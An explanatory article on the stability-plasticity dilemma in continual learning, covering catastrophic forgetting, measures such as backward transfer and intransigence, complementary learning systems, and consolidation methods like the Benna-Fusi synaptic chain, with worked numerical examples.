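# The stability-plasticity dilemma in continual learning and the costs and benefits of memory consolidation

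## What stability and plasticity mean and how each is measured

In continual learning, one system is trained on data whose distribution changes over time, usually without full access to the earlier data. The system needs stability, the ability to keep its performance on what it learned earlier, and plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. The stability-plasticity dilemma is the conflict between these two needs. In most artificial neural networks, learning something new also changes the parts of the network that older abilities depend on. Consolidation, one response to the dilemma, transfers what a fast-changing memory has learned into a slow-changing one, or makes parts of the network change less.

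### Weights, loss and a sequence of tasks

An artificial neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a label. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers on a set of examples, and training looks for weights that make the loss small. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, many times over:

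$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha g, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta \, \ell(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $\ell$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the size of the step.

Ordinary training draws examples at random from one fixed collection, so over many steps every part of the collection influences the weights. In continual learning, the examples often arrive as a sequence of tasks. A network might first learn to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then twos from threes. While it trains on the second pair, the loss contains no term for the first, and nothing in the update rule preserves the network's earlier answers.

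A network with a single weight $w$ is enough to show the effect. Suppose the loss is $(w-1)^2$ on task 1 and $(w-3)^2$ on task 2. Training on task 1 brings the weight to 1. Training on task 2 with a step size of 0.25 then moves it to 2, then 2.5, and on towards 3. The task 2 loss falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25, while the task 1 loss rises from 0 to 1 to 2.25 and ends near 4. A weight of 2 gives a loss of 1 on each task, but gradient descent on task 2 alone continues past it.

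With many weights, the outcome depends on the angle between the new task's gradient, $g$, and the old task's gradient, $g_{old}$. A small gradient step on the new task changes the old loss by roughly $-\alpha \, g \cdot g_{old}$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, use the sign of this product as a test. If $g \cdot g_{old}$ is negative, a step that helps the new task will probably raise the loss on the old one.

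### From adaptive resonance to catastrophic forgetting

The stability-plasticity dilemma comes from brain theory and, as *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2* stresses, concerns the balance between fast learning and stable memory. Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the name to his 1980 work and gives the example that people learn to recognise a new friend's face without suddenly forgetting what their family looks like. He had introduced adaptive resonance theory (ART) in 1976, after finding that networks which sort inputs into categories without a teacher could learn unstably. The dilemma is therefore older than the experiments on forgetting that made it famous.

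Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, describe a network with two interacting parts. An attentional subsystem handles familiar events, refining their categories and building expectations of what members of each category should look like. Carpenter and Grossberg argue that this subsystem alone must be either too rigid to form a category for an unfamiliar pattern or so unstable that it keeps recoding the categories it already has. They therefore add an orienting subsystem. When an input matches the active expectation badly, this second subsystem sends a reset signal that switches off the active category, and the network searches for a better one or forms a new one. A single parameter, vigilance, sets how large a mismatch the network tolerates, and higher vigilance produces finer categories.

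The design protects old categories by storing unfamiliar patterns separately, so it needs spare capacity. Protecting old learning is also not always desirable. Grossberg points out that the settings that controlled an infant's arm would be harmful if they persisted into adulthood, and he calls catastrophic forgetting a good property in spatial and motor learning. Any measure of stability is therefore meaningful only if the old ability is still worth having.

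The severity of the problem in ordinary networks became clear in 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on simple sums using backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients layer by layer. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. The network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly. It then trained only on the 17 sums that contain a two, while the experimenters kept testing it on the ones. Within one to five trials, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network answered none of them correctly.

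In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs such as the nonsense syllable "dax" with the word "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the old pairs gradually, but when McCloskey and Cohen also built a network version of this task, they again found an abrupt loss. They called this catastrophic interference, a term still used alongside catastrophic forgetting.

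Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar result in networks that studied items in sequence and then had to recognise them. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. They also had trouble telling studied items from unstudied ones, and this ability declined or varied erratically as learning continued.

Both experiments counted an old pattern as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured savings, or how quickly a network relearns the old material. They often found that a network that no longer gave any correct answers could recover them very quickly. French adds that later work also found deeper losses. He also reports an experiment by McRae and Hetherington in which interference disappeared after the network had first trained on a random sample from a highly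 regular domain. The addition result therefore shows how severe forgetting can be in a small network with little relevant background, but the amount of forgetting will not be the same in every network. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, drew on such failures to explain why the brain might have both a fast and a slow memory.

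### Four failures that produce the same low score

After training on a sequence of tasks, a learner may score 60% on one of them for several reasons, and the remedies differ. It has forgotten only if it scored higher on the same task earlier, for example if it reached 90% before later training lowered its score to 60%. The time it needs to relearn the task indicates how severe the forgetting is.

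Loss of plasticity is a decline in a learner's ability to learn new material, even when no penalty restrains its weights. The natural comparison is with a fresh network of the same design trained on the same data. If the fresh network reaches 90% and the old one stalls at 60%, the old network's earlier training caused the gap. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) discusses an early version of this effect, which it calls entrenchment. In simulations of vocabulary learning, a network ended with fewer errors on words introduced early than on words introduced later, even when it was trained on both equally often. Mermillod and colleagues place entrenchment and catastrophic forgetting at opposite ends of one continuum. In their own network, changing one constant in the learning rule made the advantage of early words appear or vanish, although an earlier study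 by Ellis and Lambon Ralph had found the advantage even with that change.

A learner can also get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists further away. It may still have its old abilities and be able to learn normally. Testing the learner on a different task can distinguish this from lost plasticity. If it learns that task at normal speed but stays stuck on the original one, and the same network does better on the original task when started from other weights, then the problem is the local optimum rather than lost plasticity.

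Finally, a learner may retain an ability but fail to use it when it is needed. In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) split MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each. When the test identified the task, the network only had to choose between two digits, such as 8 and 9, and a method called Path Integral averaged 99.3% accuracy. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, the average was 57.6%. Part of this gap exists because choosing among ten digits is harder, since guessing is right half the time with two digits and a tenth of the time with ten. But storing ten examples of each earlier digit raised the ten-digit average to 78.7%, which suggests that much of the network's difficulty was in telling the tasks apart.

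These conditions can occur together. Stability alone can also be misleading. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that an agent can look stable simply because it has stopped updating.

### The standard measures

Most measures start from a table of test scores. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the learner has trained on tasks 1 to $k$, using test examples kept out of training. After $T$ tasks, the final average accuracy is

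$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced, compares the final score on each earlier task with the score right after the learner had trained on it:

$$BWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\right)$$

A negative value means that later training did harm, and a positive value means that it helped. Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the best earlier score instead:

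$$F_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} a_{l,j} - a_{T,j}\right)$$

Backward transfer and forgetting can differ for the same learner. Suppose its accuracy on task 1 is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after four successive tasks. Backward transfer is −0.2, because it compares the final accuracy with the 0.7 measured just after task 1. Forgetting is 0.3, because it compares the final accuracy with the highest earlier accuracy, the 0.8 reached after the second task.

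For plasticity, Chaudhry and colleagues define intransigence as the shortfall on the newest task against a reference model:

$$I_T = a^{*}_{T} - a_{T,T}$$

In the simplest version, $a^{*}_{T}$ is the accuracy of a model trained freely on the new task. Chaudhry and colleagues instead use a model trained on the data of all tasks so far. This suits tests that do not tell the model which task an example comes from, since a model that had seen only eights and nines would never have to rule out the other digits. A continually trained model can still score above this reference. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, plain training with a few stored examples ended 30 points above it on the newest classes but lost 64 points of accuracy on the older ones.

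Consider two learners that have each reached 90% on task 1 and then train on task 2, where a freely trained model reaches 92%.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Task 1, before training on task 2 | 90% | 90% |
| Task 1, after training on task 2 | 60% | 89% |
| Task 2 | 85% | 55% |
| Final average accuracy | 72.5% | 72% |
| Backward transfer | −30 points | −1 point |
| Forgetting | 30 points | 1 point |
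| Intransigence | 7 points | 37 points |

Learner A has a stability problem and learner B has a plasticity problem, but their averages differ by only half a point. With two tasks, the average is $(90 + 92 - F - I)/2$, so it depends only on the sum of forgetting ($F$) and intransigence ($I$), which is 37 for A and 38 for B.

In real experiments too, methods with the same average accuracy can differ in how much they forget and how well they learn new tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues found that two methods both averaged 55.8% on the MNIST test where the model was not told which task it faced. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, forgot 8 points and fell 77 points short on the newest task, a shortfall called intransigence. iCaRL, which keeps some old examples, forgot 19 points and fell 46 short. Plain training averaged 38%, forgetting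 62 points and falling 29 short. Adding ten stored examples per earlier digit to plain training reduced forgetting to 30 points and the shortfall to 3. A method can therefore improve on one measure without getting worse on the other, which is hard to reconcile with a strict continuum between stability and plasticity.

Over a long sequence, intransigence on the newest task is little guide to how well the network learned the tasks in between. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction (2024)* reports learning accuracy, the average score on each task just after the learner has trained on it. It can also be calculated from the other measures as $A_T - \frac{T-1}{T}BWT$. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on 20 tasks, each with digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, its final average was 53% and its backward transfer was −8 points, which implies a learning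 accuracy of about 61%. With five passes, the network learned each task much better, raising learning accuracy to about 81%, but it forgot so much that backward transfer fell to −40 points and the final average to 43%.

Learning accuracy also helps in interpreting the forgetting measure, which is biased in favor of poor learners. A learner that never exceeds 55% on a task can lose at most 55 points, so poor learning early in a sequence can look like good retention later. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato add forward transfer, which is the accuracy on a task before any training on it minus the accuracy of an untrained network. It measures whether earlier learning helps with a later task.

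### Falls and rebounds during training

All these measures compare scores at the ends of tasks, and a great deal can happen in between. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato note that testing more often turns each column of the table into a learning curve. Write $a_j(t)$ for the accuracy on task $j$ at training step $t$. The largest fall is

$$D_j = \max_{s \le t}\left(a_j(s) - a_j(t)\right)$$

and the recovery is the rise from the bottom of that fall, at step $t_{low}$, to the best later score:

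$$R_j = \max_{u \ge t_{low}} a_j(u) - a_j(t_{low})$$

The recovery counts as a rebound if it returns the learner to at least its earlier level, that is, if $R_j \ge D_j$. After a plateau, the learner has no drop to recover from, so the size of the rebound is the rise above the plateau.

Suppose a learner's accuracy on task 1 drops from 90% to 50% soon after training on task 2 begins, then finishes at 91%. Its backward transfer is +1 point, which does not reflect its largest fall of 40 points or its rebound of 41. If it had finished at 75%, the 25-point recovery would not have counted as a rebound, and 15 points of forgetting would have remained. Meinert and colleagues treat such temporary drops, known as the stability gap, as a failure distinct from lasting forgetting. The distinction matters most for a system that people use while it is still learning, because they experience the drop to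 50%.

The largest measured fall in accuracy depends on how often one tests. Infrequent tests can miss a brief collapse, while frequent tests pick up noise. If each test uses a fresh sample of 1,000 examples and the true accuracy is 90%, each measurement has a standard error of almost one percentage point, and taking the largest fall over hundreds of tests selects the pair whose sampling errors most exaggerate it. Sampling error could therefore explain a fall of two or three points on such a curve, but not a fall of 40.

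## How a fast memory is consolidated into a slow one

A learner with two memories can change one quickly and the other very little at each step. If the fast memory briefly collapses, the slow one hardly changes. This design came from research on amnesia, and researchers have since turned it into several algorithms for artificial neural networks.

### Complementary learning systems

In 1957, Scoville and Milner described HM, a patient who had had large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue surgically removed on both sides of his brain. HM could barely form new memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, although older ones seemed intact. McClelland and colleagues built their 1995 theory around this difference between recent and older memories. Monkeys with similar damage did badly on material they had learned two or four weeks before surgery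 but not on older material. In some severe human cases, the memory loss reached back 15 years or more.

Animals with hippocampal damage did better on older material than on recent material. In two studies of rats, those that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience later performed at chance, while those that lost it after a longer delay did much better. Something outside the hippocampus must have grown stronger between the experience and the damage. Storing every memory twice, in a hippocampal form that fades quickly and another form that fades slowly, would not explain this result, because decay can only make an older memory weaker.

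McClelland and colleagues propose that the hippocampus first stores an experience by rapidly changing its own synapses, the connections between neurons. It later reinstates the same pattern of activity in the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which changes the synapses there a little each time. After enough repetitions, these small changes support the memory without the hippocampus.

On this account, the neocortex has to learn slowly. Network models learn what many experiences have in common when they are trained on each item gradually and mixed with others. A network that learns new items all at once overwrites old ones, as McCloskey and Cohen's addition network did. Reinstatement mixes new memories with old ones over weeks or years.

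Later experiments weakened the claim that the neocortex must always learn slowly. *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* recounts that rats that had learned where to find particular flavours in an arena could rapidly consolidate new flavour-place pairings that fitted what they had learned, but not pairings that clashed with it. McClelland (2013) amended the theory to allow for this in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information*. Slow learning protects old knowledge from conflicting new information, so there is less to protect when the two agree.

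A second amendment concerns the hippocampus. In the 1995 theory, the hippocampus stores separate episodes and the neocortex slowly discovers the structure they share. But people can pick up regularities in a stream of pictures or sounds within minutes, which is too fast for the neocortex. Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, review evidence that the hippocampus itself contains a fast and a slower learner. One pathway, through the dentate gyrus and region CA3, stores each episode in largely separate neurons. A more direct pathway to region CA1 learns in smaller steps and uses overlapping groups of neurons, so over minutes or hours it can capture what episodes share.

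The clearest support comes from mice in which experimenters blocked the connection from CA3 to CA1. These mice had trouble associating a place with a shock after a single experience, but over several days they learned the position of a hidden platform in a pool as quickly as normal mice. In another study, switching off CA1 slowed the updating of learned reward probabilities, but switching off CA3 or the dentate gyrus did not. The human evidence is less direct. Amnesic patients scored at or near chance on tests of regularities they had just seen or heard, but they were tested only after the learning phase, so they may have learned the regularities and then forgotten them. Some imaging studies found the same changes across all parts of the hippocampus, and rival accounts give the direct pathway a supporting role in storing episodes. Schapiro helped build the model that the review assesses.

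This evidence replaces a division between two brain structures with a range of learning speeds, including at least one between those of the fast hippocampal store and the neocortex. The reason for slow learning still holds, because the overlapping code of the direct pathway is also open to interference. In a series of behavioural experiments, people showed signs of having merged related memories only when the training had interleaved them. The two pathways in the model also learn independently, so the review is much more relevant to how the brain divides the work of learning than to how memories move from one store to another.

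### The two-speed update

The simplest algorithm for that transfer needs one line. Let $f$ be a weight in the fast store and $s$ the matching weight in the slow store. After every training step, the slow weight moves a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards the fast one:

$$s \leftarrow s + \varepsilon (f - s)$$

Suppose both weights start at 0 and the fast weight then jumps to 1 and stays there. Each step shrinks the gap between them by a factor of $1-\varepsilon$, so after $n$ steps

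$$s_n = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a disturbance that lasts 50 steps moves the slow weight by $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$. If the fast weight then returns to 0, the slow weight drifts back too. A bad solution that lasts 5,000 steps moves the slow weight by $1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993$, so the slow store has absorbed 99% of it. Changing $\varepsilon$ shifts the boundary between brief and lasting:

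| $\varepsilon$ | Absorbed after 50 steps | Absorbed after 5,000 steps | Steps to absorb half |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 39% | almost 100% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 99% | 693 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 39% | 6,931 |

The slow weight is a running average of the fast weight's past values, with recent values counting most and an effective window of about $1/\varepsilon$ steps. Averaging removes errors that are short compared with this window and keeps long ones. Short errors can still affect the slow weight if they are large or repeated. A 50-step disturbance of size 20 moves it by 0.98. If the fast weight is 1 for 50 steps in every 500 and 0 otherwise, the slow weight settles around 0.1.

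The formula does not depend on whether the fast weight's new value is better or worse than the old one. An improvement that lasts 50 steps moves the slow weight 5% of the way to the new value, and so does an error of that length. Averaging also delays the repair once the slow store has absorbed a bad solution. Even if the fast weight returns to the right value immediately after the 5,000 bad steps in the example, the slow weight needs 693 steps to undo half of the damage and about 3,000 to come within 0.05 of the right value. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would have kept more of the bad solution out, but the slow store would also have absorbed good solutions more slowly.

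Bhasin, Raymond and Goldman (2024), in *Synaptic weight dynamics underlying memory consolidation*, analyzed the same trade-off in the reflex that steadies the gaze by moving the eyes when the head turns. In their model, a site in the cerebellum quickly learns how large the eye movement should be, and a site in the brainstem slowly accumulates what the first has learned. When the required size varied randomly between training sessions, the slow site settled near the average and the fast site learned each session's difference from it. This kept errors small at both the start and end of a session, which a single site could not do at any one learning rate. But when the average itself changed, a slowly consolidating circuit made larger errors for many sessions. Faster consolidation shortened this lag but made the lasting memory noisier.

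In the model of Bhasin and colleagues, the circuit must also reset the fast site's output to its baseline after training. The slow site adds up that output, so it keeps changing for as long as the output differs from its baseline. Without a reset, the slow weight would overshoot the right value. The one-line rule needs no reset because its slow weight stops changing when it reaches the fast one.

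Under the one-line rule, the slow weights never affect the fast ones, so if the learner acts on its fast weights alone, its performance can still collapse completely even when the slow weights hold a good average. The slow weights protect performance only if the learner acts on them, combines them with the fast weights, or uses them to pull the fast weights back.

### The Benna-Fusi chain

Physicists and neuroscientists reached that last option by studying single synapses. If a synapse has only a weak and a strong setting and flips easily between them, it loses old memories exponentially fast as new ones arrive. If it flips rarely, it keeps old memories but barely records new ones. In 2005 Fusi and colleagues proposed the cascade model, which gives each of the two strengths a series of states. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024)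 explains that this makes memories fade approximately as a power of time, which is far slower than exponential decay.

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, replaced the states with a chain of continuous variables, $u_1$ to $u_m$, inside every synapse. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synaptic weight that the network uses, and learning pours liquid in or takes it out. Liquid then flows between neighbours until their levels match. The flow from beaker $k$ to the next one is

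$$J_k = g_{k,k+1}\,(u_k - u_{k+1})$$

and each level rises or falls with the difference between what flows in and what flows out:

$$C_1 \frac{du_1}{dt} = \text{input} - J_1, \qquad C_k \frac{du_k}{dt} = J_{k-1} - J_k \quad (k > 1)$$

Here $C_k$ is the area of beaker $k$ and $g_{k,k+1}$ is the width of the tube to the next one. The last beaker leaks into a reservoir, so $u_{m+1} = 0$. Benna and Fusi double the area and halve the tube width from each beaker to the next, with $C_k = 2^{k-1}$ and $g_{k,k+1} = 2^{-k-2}$. The ratio $C_k/g_{k,k+1}$, which sets how slowly a beaker empties into the next, therefore quadruples with each beaker, from 8 for the first to more than two million for the tenth.

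Suppose learning raises $u_1$ from 0 to 1 while every other variable is 0. In the first unit of time, an eighth of the liquid flows into the second beaker. The first beaker's level falls to 0.875, but the second's rises only to 0.0625 because it is twice as wide. After another unit of time, the levels in the first three beakers are 0.773, 0.111 and 0.001. If new learning now pushed $u_1$ down to 0, liquid would flow back from the second beaker and partly restore the old weight.

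Memories fade slowly in the chain because its beakers change at different speeds. A single slow weight with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ keeps 37% of a change after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. In the chain, the trace of a change fades roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so between steps 1,000 and 10,000 it falls only to about a third of its strength. Benna and Fusi show that this is about the slowest useful rate. The variance of the weight is the sum of the squares of all past contributions, and if these faded any more slowly, the noise from old memories would grow without a practical limit. A row of identical beakers also gives $1/\sqrt{t}$, but the number of beakers needed grows with the square root of the time covered. If the beakers' areas double and the tubes narrow along the chain, the number grows only with the logarithm of that time.

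Making a network 100 times larger lengthens memory lifetimes about 10 times in the cascade model and nearly 100 times in the chain. These results assume that the memories are random and unrelated, and that an ideal observer reads them directly from the synapses. A network learning a real task makes correlated changes to its weights, and its behaviour depends on many weights at once, so longer memory in each weight does not guarantee better memory for the task.

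### The chain in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, and its changing behaviour alters the data it learns from. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018) tested the chain in this setting in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*. Their first agent searched a grid of 100 squares for a reward that moved to the opposite corner every 10,000 episodes. It kept a table of values, each estimating the future reward for one action in one square, and stored each value in a chain of three variables. An ordinary agent took a long time to relearn after every move. Agents with chains were equally slow at the first move but much faster later on. While their first variables held value only around the current reward, the deeper ones still held value around the old corner, and the flow from the deeper variables back to the first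 helped the agent find the reward when it returned there.

Kaplanis and colleagues then gave each weight of a neural network a chain of 30 variables and alternated training between two simple games, balancing a pole on a cart and catching falling fruit. Ordinary networks learned to balance the pole at first, but often failed to relearn it after training on the other game. The network with chains relearned it quickly every time. The researchers ran the ordinary network at several learning rates, so it is unlikely that the chains helped only by slowing learning. Each network had some separate parameters for each game, so it received the identity of the current game, but the consolidation did not use that information.

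The chain also helped within a single game. An agent that balances the pole well stops seeing tilted poles, and its network can overwrite what it learned about correcting them. When agents trained only on their latest experience, no ordinary agent maintained a good policy, while the agent with chains balanced the pole perfectly in most runs. In the fruit game, where a good player still meets varied situations, the ordinary agent learned a little faster. The chain sometimes slowed early learning in the alternating games too. These results come from three runs per agent on easy problems, and in early trials on Atari games the agents with chains struggled to match ordinary ones.

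Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the chain as a penalty. If $U_k$ collects the $k$-th variables of all the weights, and $L$ is the training loss, then the chain's updates are gradient steps on

$$L(U_1) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} g_{k,k+1}\,\lVert U_k - U_{k+1}\rVert^2$$

The current weights are penalised for differing from their own history at many timescales. But the size of a change in weights doesn't reliably indicate how much behaviour will change. Kaplanis and colleagues therefore treated each $U_k$ as a network with its own policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action. They replaced the squared distance between weights with a measure of the difference between neighbouring policies. The visible network chose the actions, and each of the seven hidden networks changed more slowly than the one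 before it.

"Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning" trained agents to move pairs of simulated bodies, switching between the two bodies every million steps. On a pair of humanoids, none of the agents without policy consolidation learned both tasks, while the agent with it kept improving on each. Cutting that agent's chain of networks from eight to four or two, with the same slowest timescale, did less harm than keeping all eight and making the slowest one faster, so the slowest timescale mattered more than the number of networks.

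When the task switched, every hidden network quickly got worse at the old task, and the visible network outperformed them at almost all times. Whatever the hidden networks preserved helped the visible network relearn, but it was not a usable policy itself.

The 2019 agent could also be slow to learn at the start of training. All the hidden networks began as copies of the untrained visible one, and Kaplanis and colleagues suggest that this left the agent "over-consolidated at the initial policy". To guard against this, their 2018 agent delayed the backward flow from variable $k+1$ to variable $k$ until after $2^k/g_{1,2}$ updates, about 1,200 for the first pair and 630,000 for the tenth. By then, the deeper variable had taken in some real experience. They proposed adding the same delay to the later method but did not test it.

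### Recall-gated consolidation

Both the one-line rule and the chain pass on every change the fast store makes. In *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*, Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2024) propose passing on only changes that agree with earlier ones. They treat a memory as a pattern $w^*$ of proposed changes to the synapses. When a pattern arrives, the fast, short-term store computes the overlap between the pattern and its own current weights, $r = w \cdot w^*$. The slow, long-term store learns from the pattern only if $r$ is at least a threshold $\theta$. A pattern that has appeared recently produces a large overlap and passes the threshold, while a random one usually does not.

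Gating can help a lot when useful patterns are rare. Suppose that 1 in 100 incoming patterns is reliable, meaning that it recurs, and the rest are random. If a gate admits 10% of the reliable patterns and 0.1% of the random ones, 100,000 arrivals produce about 100 reliable updates and 99 random ones. About half of the long-term store's updates then come from reliable patterns, compared with 1 in 100 without the gate. The gate also keeps 90% of the reliable arrivals out of the long-term store, which is tolerable only because those patterns recur. In a simulation with 2,000 synapses, half in each store, the long-term half recalled a recurring pattern far more clearly with the gate than without it.

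Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar also compared the gate with synapse-level mechanisms such as the Benna-Fusi chain, using the longest average interval between repetitions of a pattern at which the system could still recall it. For repetitions at random times, this interval grew in proportion to the number of repetitions in both designs, but it started considerably higher in the gated one. The gated system did better still when repetitions came in bursts separated by long gaps. If the timing was bursty enough, doubling the number of repetitions quadrupled the gated system's tolerable interval but only doubled the chain's.

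An error that recurs will pass a gate of this kind, but the measure of agreement, the overlap, depends on the task. When the learner predicts labels, the overlap measures how well the short-term store's prediction matches the true label. When it learns from reward, the overlap is the reward multiplied by the agent's confidence in its chosen action, so only confident, rewarded choices enter the long-term store. This excludes unrewarded habits, but a habit that brings a modest reward can still enter while a better action goes untried.

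Errors that repeat many times in quick succession need a different gate, because they soon overlap strongly with the short-term store. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar suggest a gate that admits only patterns with an intermediate overlap. These are familiar enough to have occurred before, but not so recent that they must belong to the same burst. The long-term store then learns best from spaced repetitions, as flies, rodents and people do.

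### Consolidation under gradual change

Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, test the Benna-Fusi chain in environments that drift instead of switching abruptly. In the first, an agent moves through four simulated rooms with a slippery floor, where a random action sometimes replaces the one the agent chose. The probability of this drifts between 0 and 0.45. The agent earns a reward for reaching one box and a penalty for reaching another. The boxes swap roles when the task changes, and the agent goes through the pair of tasks twice. The second set of tests uses four bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from a simple running "half-cheetah" to a humanoid. Each body's mass changes every ten episodes, following a noisy wave.

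Chua and colleagues compared the chain with another stabilising method, elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, and with two methods meant to restore plasticity. Continual backpropagation repeatedly resets a network's least useful units. Plasticity injection freezes the last layer partway through training and adds fresh trainable weights beside it. Averaged over five random seeds, the chain beat elastic weight consolidation, and both beat the two plasticity methods. Continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on the plain agent and collapsed completely on the humanoid.

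The chain helped when applied to the part of the network that estimates future reward directly, but it usually helped more when applied to successor features. These predict how often the agent will meet features of its surroundings, and the agent uses them to calculate the expected reward. Larger versions of the ordinary networks did not perform as well, so the extra weights in the chain do not explain the improvement.

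The advantage of successor features depended on the kind of drift. When mass changes were limited to a quarter of the maximum, consolidating the direct reward estimates generally worked better in MuJoCo. With the humanoid, neither kind of consolidation helped much because the environment hardly changed. When large changes followed a non-repeating wave, consolidating the reward estimates was again better for the two more complex bodies. Under fully random drift, consolidating successor features and consolidating reward estimates worked about equally well in MuJoCo. A slow store is most useful when old conditions return, as they do on a repeating wave, because its average of past conditions then also fits future ones.

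Chua and colleagues varied the number of consolidation variables to see which speeds mattered. In MuJoCo, agents with six or nine variables learned better than agents with three or none. In the four rooms, agents with six or nine also did better than those with fewer, with no clear difference between six and nine. A separate version of the agent learned how much weight to give each of the slower variables. It gave most weight to the fastest of them in MuJoCo and weighted them almost equally in the four rooms. The slowest variables therefore improved learning even in MuJoCo, where the agent relied on them less from moment to moment.

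Chua and colleagues conclude that instability limited their agents more than a lack of plasticity did, but they judged adaptation from the rewards and did not measure plasticity directly. The failure of the resets is weaker evidence than it seems, because resetting a network that has lost plasticity can also do harm. Chua and colleagues note that plasticity injection can hurt the part of an agent that estimates future reward. Comparing the trained networks with fresh ones on the same data would have shown whether the trained networks had lost plasticity. The MuJoCo runs also lasted only two million steps, so they provide little evidence about plasticity after much longer training.

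The method also conflicts with Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Each variable in the chain should move towards its neighbour about four times more slowly than the variable before it. Adam divides out such constant factors, so all the variables would move at similar speeds and the chain would lose its slow memories. Chua and colleagues therefore apply the transfers between variables as plain updates outside the optimiser, and warn that combining the method with Adam can make training unstable. Their agents still used Adam for the task gradients, as did the 2018 agents of Kaplanis and colleagues. Because the transfers must run one after another, the consolidated successor-feature agent was the slowest agent tested, and each added variable slowed it further.

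## Why consolidation can hold a learner at a poor solution

A slow store or a penalty on change resists useful changes as well as harmful ones, so it can keep a learner away from a better solution. A learner with one weight is enough to show how this happens and when the learner can still reach the better solution.

### A fixed anchor between two solutions

Let $A$ be the loss on the old data and $B$ the loss on the new data:

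$$A(\theta) = (\theta^2 - 1)^2, \qquad B(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 2)^2$$

The old loss is zero at both −1 and 1, with a hump of height 1 between them. The new loss, $B$, is zero only at 2. The learner has trained on the old data and sits at −1, which fits those data as well as 1 does. Once the new data arrive, −1 is much worse than 1, because $B$ is 4.5 at −1 and only 0.5 at 1.

Gradient descent on $B$ alone takes the weight to 2, where the old loss is 9. To prevent this collapse, the learner can keep a simple record of how $A$ behaves near −1. The second derivative of $A$, which measures how sharply the loss curves, is $12\theta^2 - 4$, or 8 at the old solution. The parabola that fits $A$ best at that point is therefore $4(\theta+1)^2$. Adding it to the new loss anchors the learner at −1:

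$$B(\theta) + 4(\theta+1)^2$$

The slope of this sum is $9\theta + 6$, so training stops at −2/3. If the learner instead trains on both sets of data, it minimizes $A + B$, whose slope is $4\theta^3 - 3\theta - 2$. This slope is negative everywhere to the left of 1.10, so gradient descent with small steps moves all the way from −1 to 1.10.

| Training loss | Final weight | Old loss $A$ | New loss $B$ |
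|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting point) | −1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| $B$ alone | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| $B$ plus the anchor | −0.67 | 0.31 | 3.56 |
| $A + B$ | 1.10 | 0.04 | 0.41 |

The anchor prevents the collapse, but both losses end up higher than they would after training on all the data. The learner stops at a point that is not a local minimum of $A + B$, since a small step to the right would lower the sum. It stops there only because the parabola is a poor approximation of $A$ far from −1. The parabola exceeds the true old loss by $(\theta+1)^3(3-\theta)$. This error is less than 0.1 when the weight is within about 0.3 of −1, but at the other good solution, $\theta = 1$, the parabola equals 16 while the true old loss is 0.

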